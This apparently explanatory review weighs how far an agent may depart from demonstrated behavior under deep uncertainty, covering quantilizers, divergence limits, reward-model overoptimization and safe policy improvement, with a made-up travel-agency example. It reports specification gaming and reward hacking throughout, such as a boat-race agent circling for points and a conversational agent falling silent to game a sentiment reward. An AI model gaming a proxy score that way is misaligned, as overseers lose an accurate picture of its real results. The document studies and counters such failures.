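# How Far an Agent Should Depart from Demonstrated Behavior under Deep Uncertainty

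## The choice between copying and departing

Many artificial agents learn a task by copying people who already do it well. Copying keeps an agent close to behavior with a known record, but also close to its teachers' level of skill. An agent that departs from that behavior to do better on some measure of success may far outperform its teachers, or may fail in ways nobody foresaw. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) pose this problem in *Conformal Policy Control* as the question "How much behavior change is too much?"

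The choice between copying and departing is hardest when nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the failures. Engineers and policy analysts have worked on such choices for decades, and two of their ideas recur below. Info-gap theory is a method for working out how wrong an estimate can be before a decision fails. Robust satisficing is the rule of choosing the option that stays good enough under the widest range of error.

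### Demonstrations, scores and hidden costs

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduces most of the terms through a small example. A woman at an expensive travel agency looks after three fussy clients. When one of them needs a restaurant for the night, she makes four yes-or-no choices: whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. She gives the same client different answers on different nights because clients like variety. She chooses by intuition and could not write down the odds she uses.

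Her recorded choices, together with the situations she made them in, are *demonstrations*. The probabilities with which she chooses form the *base distribution*, D, which the agency can only estimate from the record. *Imitation* means choosing with those same probabilities. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, allow the demonstrator to be any proficient agent, including an older and slower program.

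Now suppose the agency wants more than a stand-in and gives the agent a number to raise, such as the rating out of 100 that each client leaves the next morning. This rating is a *proxy score*, U, an explicit but imperfect measure of what the agency cares about. A client may give an impressive dinner full marks but, after a week of such dinners, book the next holiday with another agency. Losses that the rating leaves out are the *hidden cost*.

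Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the same split by writing true performance as the explicit reward plus an implicit reward that nobody has written down. Hidden cost is the negative of the implicit reward, and k is its average when the demonstrator acts. Carey expects k to be tolerable because a good teacher may leave something out of her instructions as long as she shows it in her behavior. For example, the woman at the agency may never book three tasting menus in a row, even though no rating has ever discouraged it.

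### What copying protects

If the demonstrator rarely causes an outcome, a faithful copy of her will rarely cause it either, even if the outcome is a harm nobody has named. This makes imitation very attractive, because the agency does not have to list what could go wrong.

Real copies are imperfect, however, and one mistake can put an agent in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it has no demonstrations to follow and further mistakes become likely. Cohen and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that in the simplest training scheme the bound on the copy's errors grows with the square of the number of steps. Their own agent asks for help instead of guessing. It keeps a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted her actions so far, and gives every action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns it. Where those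 models disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent hands the decision back to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

They proved that if an event is unlikely under the demonstrator, its probability under this imitator is bounded, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing about her. They also proved that the imitator's requests for help become rare. In a simulation of the travel agency, a client would quit once the evidence of wrongly chosen restaurants exceeded odds of 100 to 1. The agent had about half a million candidate models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, a client made a request on about three in eight steps. The agent asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

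The guarantee holds only if the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, as she was in the simulation. The safety is also relative to her, so if she regularly does harm, the copy will too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise warn that an agent can pick up a flawed expert's errors, particularly in unusual cases.

### What copying gives up

Staying close to the demonstrations also limits how much an agent can gain. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations, because without a reward or another correcting signal, an agent cannot tell the expert's mistakes from the expert's skill.

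*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when several demonstrators contribute equally to the record, a perfect copy's expected result cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. The copy chooses each action with the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs. If one clerk's choices average 40 and another's average 60, the copy's choices will average 50.

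Their chess experiments are compatible with the cap on exact copies, even though two of the three models outplayed the people they learned from. They trained the models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, then had each model almost always play the move it had found most probable. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, while the third did not beat its best teachers. The proposed explanation is that different players make different mistakes, so always choosing the most common move works like a majority vote and cancels many of the blunders. But an agent that plays common moves more often than people do, and rare moves hardly at all, is no longer strictly imitating them. The experiments show that an agent can depart from demonstrated behavior by favoring common choices as well as by avoiding them.

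Unusual actions have produced bigger gains. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's Go program of that name learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. In the second game of its 2016 match with the champion Lee Sedol, it played Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used and helped it win. A faithful imitator would almost never have played that move. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues more generally that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data, so an agent has to learn from the consequences of its own actions to reach them.

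Go is a favorable case for that argument because winning is the only aim and the score fully captures it. Silver and Sutton distinguish closed problems with precisely defined rewards from open-ended ones, and suggest that feedback from users could correct the reward as the agent learns. That may work, but only if the correction comes before the damage. Carey collects cases in which agents earned high scores without producing good results. An agent playing the boat-racing game Coastrunners circled endlessly to hit a single boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. A pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. These failures hurt no one, but *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a more harmful case in which an agent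 has the task of making money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash.

### How deep the uncertainty goes

If the agency knew the probability of every loss, it could pick the departure with the best balance of expected gains and losses. Decision theorists call that situation *risk*. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) starts from the classic scheme of Luce and Raiffa, in which *uncertainty* covers cases where the probabilities are unknown or meaningless. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) uses a finer scale of five levels. The table lists them, with travel agency examples added for this report.

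| Level | What people know | At the travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Everything, exactly; an ideal nobody attains | How each client will react to each dinner |
| Statistical uncertainty | Probabilities that describe the doubt adequately | Long records show how often clients leave after a dull week |
| Scenario uncertainty | A range of possible outcomes, without probabilities | A rival may open, or tasting menus may go out of fashion |
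| Recognised ignorance | That they do not understand the mechanism | Clients are leaving and nobody can say what drives them away |
| Total ignorance | Not even that something is missing | A harm that has occurred to no one |

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure. They also connect the lowest levels with what philosophers and economists call *unawareness*, the failure to conceive of some possible state, action or outcome. Someone who doesn't know the odds can still assume the worst about every event they have thought of, but this gives no protection against events they haven't. Simulating large numbers of futures reveals some of those missing events, but not all of them.

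*Deep uncertainty* covers situations where we have no warrant for assigning probabilities, so it includes scenario uncertainty and everything below it. Usage varies, and Mogensen and Thorstad report that there is no agreed taxonomy. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about values, where people can describe the outcomes but may not agree on how to weigh them. This matters for hidden costs because one manager may regret losing a client whom another would be glad to lose.

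Walker and colleagues point out that statistical treatment of uncertainty assumes data representative of the circumstances in which people will use the model. The woman's record represents her own mix of choices. If an agent only makes some of her familiar choices more often than she did, the record remains nearly representative. As Prinster and colleagues stress, the agent knows its own new frequencies, so it can reweight the old observations to match, provided that somebody recorded the harm in question and that the world still responds as it used to. An agent has no representative data if it books places she would never have considered, or repeats a single choice so often that clients and restaurants start to react. Even an agent with a good record of demonstrations therefore partly determines how deep its uncertainty is, because uncertainty tends to increase with distance from the record.

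Walker and colleagues compare two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart his voyage around the globe years ahead. Lewis and Clark, heading into the unexplored American West, knew they would meet forks in the route but could not foresee where or when. Plans for a journey like Lewis and Clark's have to work in many situations or be easy to change on the way.

### A stopping point, and three tests for it

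A *stopping point* is the degree of departure beyond which the agent should not go. Most systems that improve on a trusted behavior already have one, usually a cap on how far the new behavior may diverge from the old. Prinster and colleagues observe that practitioners tend to treat the cap as a setting to tune. The user wants an outcome, such as harm below a certain rate, but has to find out by trial and error which cap produces it. In a dangerous setting, the user needs to avoid such trials.

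The running example uses a simpler dial. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed, ranks the demonstrator's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. At q = 1 this is plain imitation. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent comes to choose only the highest-scoring action the demonstrator ever takes, as Carey notes. Suppose that the demonstrators' proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Copying then averages 50. The top fraction q occupies the scores from 100(1 − q) up to 100, and its average is the midpoint of that stretch:

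average proxy score = 100 − 50q

These figures, like the rest of the running example, were made up for this reference. Choosing among the top half of actions gives an average score of 75, among the top tenth 95, and among the top hundredth 99.5. Halving q from 1 to 0.5 therefore adds 25 points, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 4.5. The average score keeps rising as q falls, so the reason to stop lowering q has to come from the hidden cost. Each action that remains becomes 1/q times as frequent as it was under the demonstrators, or a hundred times as frequent at q = 0.01, whether or not it carries a hidden cost.

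A stopping point in this example is a value of q. Anyone can name a value, but it is harder to tell whether that value follows from anything or only restates a threshold somebody chose. Three tests, also devised for this reference, help distinguish the two cases.

First, each number used to calculate the stopping point should have a reason that doesn't depend on the desired answer. Suppose the agency requires an average score of at least 80. The number has such a reason if the agency's books show that it loses money below 80. It doesn't if the manager felt comfortable with the top 40 percent and worked back to 80 from there (100 − 50 × 0.4), because the calculation then only returns the 40 percent she started with.

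Second, the advice should not change when the same situation is described differently. Without probabilities, the agency might treat every outcome on its list as equally likely. If the list contains "stays" and "leaves", the chance of leaving is one half, but it rises to two thirds if "leaves" is split into "goes to a rival" and "gives up traveling". A limit based on these chances would then tighten even though nothing about the clients has changed. Nor should the limit move because someone rescored the same dinners out of 10.

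Third, evidence should be able to show that the stopping point is wrong. "Choose from the top fifth, and fewer than one client in a hundred will leave this season" can be tested because it makes a prediction, unlike "Choose from the top fifth, to be prudent." Under deep uncertainty, this test is the hardest to pass because the decisive evidence may be the disaster the limit was meant to prevent.

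A limit that fails the tests can still be sensible. An experienced manager who settles on the top half by feel may well be right, but then the reason to trust the limit is her experience, and the arithmetic adds nothing to it. Passing doesn't guarantee safety either, since all three tests can miss a harm that nobody has thought of.

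## Choosing the trusted behavior and a measure of departure

To limit how far an agent departs from trusted behavior, people must first choose that behavior and a way to measure distance from it. They make both choices before calculating anything, and the same cap can be strict or lax depending on what they choose.

### The demonstrator and the record

The demonstrator does not have to be outstanding. To let an agent learn without entering unsafe situations, *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) requires only that the trusted behavior be safe and varied. Without variety, the agent has nothing to choose from. If the woman at the travel agency sent everyone to the same bistro, both the top 40 percent and the top 1 percent of her choices would be that bistro.

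Her skill still matters because it sets the standard below which the agent counts as failing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* as optimizing a proxy score and getting a worse true result than the base behavior. An agency with mediocre base behavior may therefore accept an agent that a better agency would reject.

The record may also leave out part of what made her behavior safe. It may list her bookings but not her calls to warn the kitchen about an allergy. An agent that makes the same bookings without the calls is not repeating her behavior, and its average hidden cost may exceed k even at q = 1. The agent can also learn little from a quiet winter's bookings about a summer when good tables run out by noon.

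Filtering the record also changes the baseline. If the agency keeps only the half of her bookings it likes best and uses them as the base distribution, a perfect copy of that half already makes each remaining choice twice as often as she did. Picking from the top 40 percent of that half raises the likelihood ratio to 5 relative to her original behavior, but the agency would calculate 2.5 because it compares against the filtered half.

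The measured distance also depends on how finely the actions are described. If the agent raises Italian restaurants from 10 percent of bookings to 20 percent, the ratio is 2. But if the whole increase goes to one trattoria that she chose once in a thousand bookings, the ratio for that trattoria is about 100. Merging actions into broader categories can shrink the measured distance but never increase it. The agency should therefore keep actions separate wherever their harms might differ, which requires some idea of what the harms are.

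Lim and colleagues describe two ways to build a baseline. Engineers can write rules or adapt a controller that already works, or they can fit a model to recordings that contain no unsafe situations. A fitted model may still give some probability to situations outside the recordings, so Lim and colleagues use it only to restrain the agent during training, not to act.

### Three measures of the same departure

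An action's likelihood ratio is its probability under the agent, P, divided by its probability under the demonstrator, D. Three common measures summarize these ratios in different ways:

- maximum likelihood ratio = the largest value of P/D
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = the average of ln(P/D) over the agent's own actions
- chi-squared divergence = the average of P/D over the agent's own actions, minus 1

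KL divergence is measured in *nats*. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the measures for several quantilizers. Its last row describes an agent that copies faithfully except that it raises one action's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent.

| Agent | Maximum ratio | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 40 percent | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| Top tenth | 10 | 2.30 | 9 |
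| Top hundredth | 100 | 4.61 | 99 |
| One rare action raised to 1 percent | 10,000,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 |

The KL figure in the last row is 0.01 × ln(10,000,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about 0.15. That is about a sixth of the figure for an agent that picks from the demonstrator's top 40 percent, even though this agent's maximum ratio is four million times larger. The KL figure is small because the logarithm reduces a ratio of ten million to about 16, and the average gives that 16 a weight of only 0.01.

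A cap on the ratio also limits KL and related measures, as Prinster and colleagues point out. For example, a maximum ratio of 2.5 keeps KL at or below 0.92 and chi-squared at or below 1.5. A cap on KL, however, does not limit the ratio. A cap on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and D give to any set of outcomes, is weaker still. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under such a cap, an optimizing agent raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected score. If those are the dangerous actions, the cap does not protect against them, even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

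The three measures in the table belong to the family of Rényi divergences. Each divergence in the family has an *order*, another number that someone must choose, which controls how heavily the largest ratios count. KL has order 1, the logarithm of one plus chi-squared has order 2, and the logarithm of the maximum ratio has infinite order.

### What each measure assumes about the harm

If the one-in-a-billion action is a disaster with a hidden cost of a billion points, it adds one point to the average hidden cost, k, under the demonstrator. The same action adds ten million points if the agent takes it with a probability of 1 percent.

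Capping the ratio at 2.5 requires knowing only that k includes the disaster, because the average of any nonnegative cost can then rise to at most 2.5 times its old value. Capping the chi-squared divergence also requires knowing the cost's standard deviation. The average cost can rise by at most that standard deviation times the square root of the divergence, here about 31,600 × 316, or ten million. The bound is accurate, but nearly all of the 31,600 comes from an event that no ordinary record contains.

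Using KL divergence to limit departure requires assuming that extremely high proxy scores are rare enough under the base behavior. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base behavior, some agents can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while their KL divergence from that behavior stays arbitrarily close to zero.

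In a calculation made for this reference, the trusted behavior has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. An agent that instead scores a million once in 10,000 tries adds 100 points to its average and departs from the trusted behavior by about 0.0017 nats. If it scores a billion once in ten million tries, it also adds 100 points, but the departure is only about 0.0000024 nats.

If those huge scores are errors, the agent gains no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means no better than the base behavior, not necessarily worse. They also proved that if the errors and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

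To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score text, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On tens of thousands of random and machine-written texts, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If an agent produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1 percent of the time, it would depart from the trusted behavior by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

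This is somewhat reassuring about those two models' scores, but it is much weaker evidence about harm they don't measure. The agency's ratings are capped at 100, so no agent can raise their average without limit, but the harm from poisoning a client has no such cap.

### Many steps and the situations they lead to

The ratio for a whole sequence of actions is the product of the ratios at each step. A ratio of 2.5 at each of 20 steps can make some sequences 2.5²⁰, or about 91 million, times as likely as under the demonstrator. KL adds across steps, so it reaches 18.3 nats. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one plus chi-squared also multiplies when the steps are independent and alike, so chi-squared reaches about 91 million too.

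How much this should worry the agency depends on the kind of harm. If each dinner is good or bad on its own, and the situations stay the same, the average hidden harm per dinner can rise only 2.5-fold. If the harm requires three tasting menus in a row, such runs can become almost 16 times as common. The harm can grow by the full factor of 91 million only if it depends on one particular sequence of 20 choices.

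In the running example, an agent that selects separately each night can discard only the worst 4.5 percent of choices if it is to keep the ratio for the whole sequence at 2.5. Its average proxy score then falls from 80 to about 52. It does better by ranking complete 20-night plans and picking from the top 40 percent, which gives an average of about 56 at the same ratio if the nightly scores are independent.

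A sequence has no finite ratio if it contains a step the demonstrator never takes. According to Chen and colleagues, her data can then give only upper and lower bounds on the agent's results, and the width of those bounds depends on further assumptions.

An agent can also take actions close to the demonstrator's and still reach very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a simulated controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients. The proxy score rewarded spending less on insulin, while the true objective was the patients' health. A controller that gave slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step was close to the baseline by any measure of actions, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

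Their remedy is to compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often an agent reaches each situation and what it does there. In the insulin simulation, the baseline scored −72.6 thousand on the true objective, and an agent that optimized the proxy without a penalty scored −599 thousand. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the baseline. A KL penalty on occupancy gave −48.9 thousand, and a chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6 thousand, not far from the −43.4 thousand of an agent trained on the true objective.

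Measuring situations instead of actions therefore mattered far more here than replacing KL with chi-squared. In a pandemic simulation, KL applied to situations alone gave the best result. The distinction between situations and actions disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Occupancy is harder to measure. Researchers have to estimate it by training a second network to distinguish the agent's situations from the baseline's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original method trained this network too little, so agents still entered situations that the baseline never reached. Training the network longer reduced those visits.

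### A limit based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues also derived a rule for how much departure a proxy score can justify. Let r be the correlation between the proxy score and the true result under the base behavior. Measured in standard deviations, the true gain over the baseline is at least

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

In the running example, picking from the top 40 percent raises the proxy score by 30 points, or 1.04 standard deviations, with a chi-squared of 1.5. The formula guarantees an improvement over copying only if the correlation r is above 0.53. Picking from the top tenth requires an r above 0.85, and picking from the top hundredth requires one above 0.985. An agency that knew r could use the formula to find how selective its agent may be.

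This seems to give a justified stopping point, but it depends entirely on r. Liu and colleagues used the same correlation in a stricter method, which trains the agent against the worst true objective that r allows. They concede that there is "currently no principled method" for choosing r. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, whereas the earlier experiments had used the true objective to choose, which is impossible when that objective is unknown. They also note that r puts no constraint on situations the baseline never visits, where the true result could be arbitrarily bad.

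The billion-point disaster shows how misleading an estimate of r can be. Suppose the agency's ratings are perfect apart from the disaster. A record of a million bookings will almost certainly not contain the disaster, so the correlation in the record will be 1. The real correlation is about 0.0009, because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variation in the true result.

### KL penalties in language-model training

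Most of the experimental evidence on departure comes from language models. Developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a *reward model* to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model while staying near a *reference model*, often one already trained on demonstrations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the score minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the reference model. Software typically spreads this KL penalty over the response's *tokens*, which are words and word fragments.

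The penalty keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores stay accurate. But according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty also limits how much the model being trained can learn.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from its reference. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons and treated its scores as the true ones. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

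One method in the study was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held in a test up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its scores by trial and error, followed a similar curve with ln d in place of the last d.

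The peak would be an excellent place to stop, but locating it requires a and b, which can't be found without access to the true score. A KL limit chosen for one method also doesn't carry over to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

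*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to them. However, an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy whose scores are always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every response correctly, so picking the top response does no harm.

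Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a restraint and propose adding a chi-squared penalty. They prove that, with this change, the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends on that policy's own average likelihood ratio to the reference, whereas with weaker methods it can depend on the worst ratio among all the policies the training might have produced. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, chi-squared had only a small advantage over KL, scoring 16.94 against 16.81. The reference scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16.

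Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the KL budget to the amount of preference data. If the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, as they assume, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, whichever is smaller. A budget that grows faster than this logarithm adds risk without benefit.

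To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If every comparison is relevant, the rule implies that 500 times as much data justifies only about twice the KL budget.

This proposal comes closer than the others to deriving the limit from something other than taste. But it establishes the budget's growth rate more firmly than its level, which depends on how many comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. The assumed bell curve also rules out heavy tails. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues located the peak using the model that served as the ground truth.

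Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason at length, bases the reward on whether the final answer is correct rather than on a reward model's predictions. It omits the penalty on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also sets the penalty to zero, while *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) keeps it for the same kind of task. Checking answers removes much of the error in the score, but the score still doesn't measure any harm in how the model reached them.

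### Distance from an imperfect copy

All of these measures need the demonstrator's probabilities, but in practice designers have only a model of her. Training makes the model give a reasonable probability to whatever she does, but the model can still give some probability to things she would never do. Suppose that she would never book a table in the wrong city, but the model gives this a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that matches the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from her.

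Cohen and colleagues proved that an optimizing agent can exploit this gap. Their theorem concerns an idealized copy that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and favors simple ones. Once something unprecedented happens, the copy cannot rule out that she would switch to some new, simple behavior. The agent can therefore switch to a plan that scores nearly the maximum and adds only a modest amount of KL, however safe the demonstrator was. More demonstrations help extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

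In their experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit per conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Falling silent used up some of the KL limit, but staying silent used very little more. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably.

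When another language model compared transcripts, it picked the original Mixtral teacher over the 10-nat agent about 85 percent of the time and over the 20-nat agent about 89 percent. Lengthening the conversations without changing the total KL budget did not reduce the agent's silence, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor total KL instead of KL per token.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring distance from the imitator described earlier, which asks for help. With high probability, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a cap on KL divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence from the demonstrator. But they report that nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation of this imitator for large models.

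### When the right action is the rare one

A limit on departure that blocks rare disasters also blocks rare successes. Jessica Taylor illustrates this with Sudoku puzzles that a person and a program can both solve, though the program cannot use the person's method. If the program learns to imitate how the person fills in a grid, the imitation will usually produce a wrong solution. An agent that has to stay close to this imitation will then fail at a task it could easily do.

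Suppose the copy produces a correct grid once in a million attempts. With a maximum ratio of 2.5, the agent solves at most 2.5 puzzles in a million. A KL limit of about 6.2 nats lets it solve half of them, but correct grids are then 500,000 times as frequent as under the copy, and nothing ensures that the agent reaches them as a person would. A maximum ratio of 2.5 would also have restricted AlphaGo's Move 37, raising its chance from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 4,000.

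For Sudoku, the designers can check the grid and drop the limit on departure. The travel agency has no such check, and an excellent booking that its demonstrator would make once in a million nights is as far from her record as an equally rare disastrous one.

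## Setting the level that counts as good enough

The *requirement*, written r_c, is the lowest result that counts as good enough. At the travel agency, it should apply to the true result, ratings minus hidden cost, because ratings alone keep rising as q shrinks. Its value may come from outside the agency, from experience, from the demonstrator's record or from the manager's wishes, and some of these sources justify it better than others.

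### Limits from outside

Some requirements exist before anyone thinks about the agent. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a foraging animal, which needs enough energy to survive the night, not the most it could find. Similarly, a firm needs to stay solvent. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes a 1968 model of a decision maker who simply minimizes the chance of bankruptcy. A legal limit would also set such a requirement, for example if a regulator closed any agency that received more than one serious complaint per thousand bookings.

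These limits pass the first test, since neither the agency's rent nor the regulator's rule depends on how selective the manager wants her agent to be. Evidence can also correct an estimate of what the agency needs to survive. If the agency averages 75 for two years and still makes money, 80 was not its break-even point. Evidence can show that the agency broke a legal limit, but not that the regulator set the limit correctly.

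The second test is harder to apply because someone has to decide what period the limit covers. An average of 80 over a year can include a month at 40, which an agency with little cash may not survive.

A survival need can also encourage risk-taking. In studies that Shinriki and colleagues cite, animals that expect to fall short of their needs tend to prefer variable food sources, while those with enough prefer reliable ones. An agency that is stuck at 70 and will close unless it reaches 80 has the same reason to gamble, so a strict requirement may push its agent further from the demonstrations.

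### Aspiration levels and when to stop looking

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described how people choose when they can't work out the best option. They use an *aspiration level*, the lowest value they will accept, and he later named this way of choosing *satisficing*. Artinger and colleagues summarize his basic model in three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an alternative meets it, and take that alternative.
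3. If nothing meets it within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and resume the search.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to settle for good enough when a better option is available, but a searcher who follows Simon's rule at least knows when to stop.

Simon used the example of selling a house. He showed how a seller who knows the probabilities of all future offers can calculate the best price to hold out for, but pointed out that real sellers rarely have this information. They start high, watch the offers come in, and adjust until they accept one. Artinger and colleagues report that virtually all the dealers in a study of online used-car sales did something similar, cutting the price at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers waited less time before each cut in areas with more people and more competing dealers.

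Occasionally the level can be calculated. Suppose candidates for a job arrive in random order and the employer must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the very best, the employer should reject the first 37 percent and then take the first candidate who is better than all of them. But this requires knowing how many candidates will come, and a shorter search is better for other goals, such as a high average quality.

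Researchers study the same problem in learning agents using *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picked. In *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) replace the usual aim of finding the best option with finding one that is good enough. They define this by a threshold for the average reward and by how confident the agent must be that an option reaches it. Depending on the exact objective, the agent explores a limited number of times or forever. They call the threshold a free parameter and assume that at least one option can meet it.

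Shinriki and colleagues simulated what happens when no option can meet the aspiration level. Their agents chose among eight options that gave rewards with different probabilities, and the aspiration level was a reward every time. An agent with a fixed level never settled on an option, and its losses relative to the best option grew steadily. An agent that lowered its level as evidence came in lost less. The fixed level did well when the researchers set it halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, but setting it there requires already knowing roughly what the search is meant to discover.

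The starting level may therefore fail the first test, though later adjustments give evidence some influence over the level. A search that never ends shows that the level is too high, but nothing shows that it is too low if the agent stops at the first option that meets it. Simon's seller avoids this problem by starting high, which he can do because turning down offers does him little harm. The travel agent has to book real dinners to find out how good they are, so starting high would send it furthest from the demonstrations when it knows least.

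### Doing at least as well as the demonstrator

The demonstrator's own performance is an attractive minimum to require because the agency has already measured it and survived at that level. *Safe policy improvement* methods use a fixed record to look for a new *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that very probably does no worse than the old one.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a performance floor and an acceptable error rate. They suggest setting the floor at the existing policy's estimated performance when the aim is to persuade someone to let a learning system replace it. Their method has four steps:

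1. Set aside four fifths of the record for testing.
2. Use the remaining fifth to find the most promising policy that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Reweight the test data by likelihood ratios, to estimate how the new policy would have done, and calculate a cautious lower bound on its average performance.
4. Adopt the policy if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise report "no solution found".

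The separate test data matter because trying two policies on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one. In experiments with a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the method approved bad policies less than 0.6 percent of the time. On a simulated driving task, the most cautious calculation of the bound needed 900 recorded runs to find an improvement, or 400 with extra precautions against overfitting. A less strict calculation could work with as few as 50.

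The guarantee weakens with repetition. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy over many rounds at twice the error rate. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to the error rate times the number of rounds. At an error rate of 5 percent, the bound reaches 50 percent after ten rounds and 100 percent after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing.

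*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the requirement differently, by counting how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the agent takes that action as often as the demonstrator did. It gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those that meet the threshold. With a threshold of 20, an agent whose record shows six honeymoon couples sent to the harbor grill would keep sending such couples there at the demonstrator's rate, however good or bad those six dinners were.

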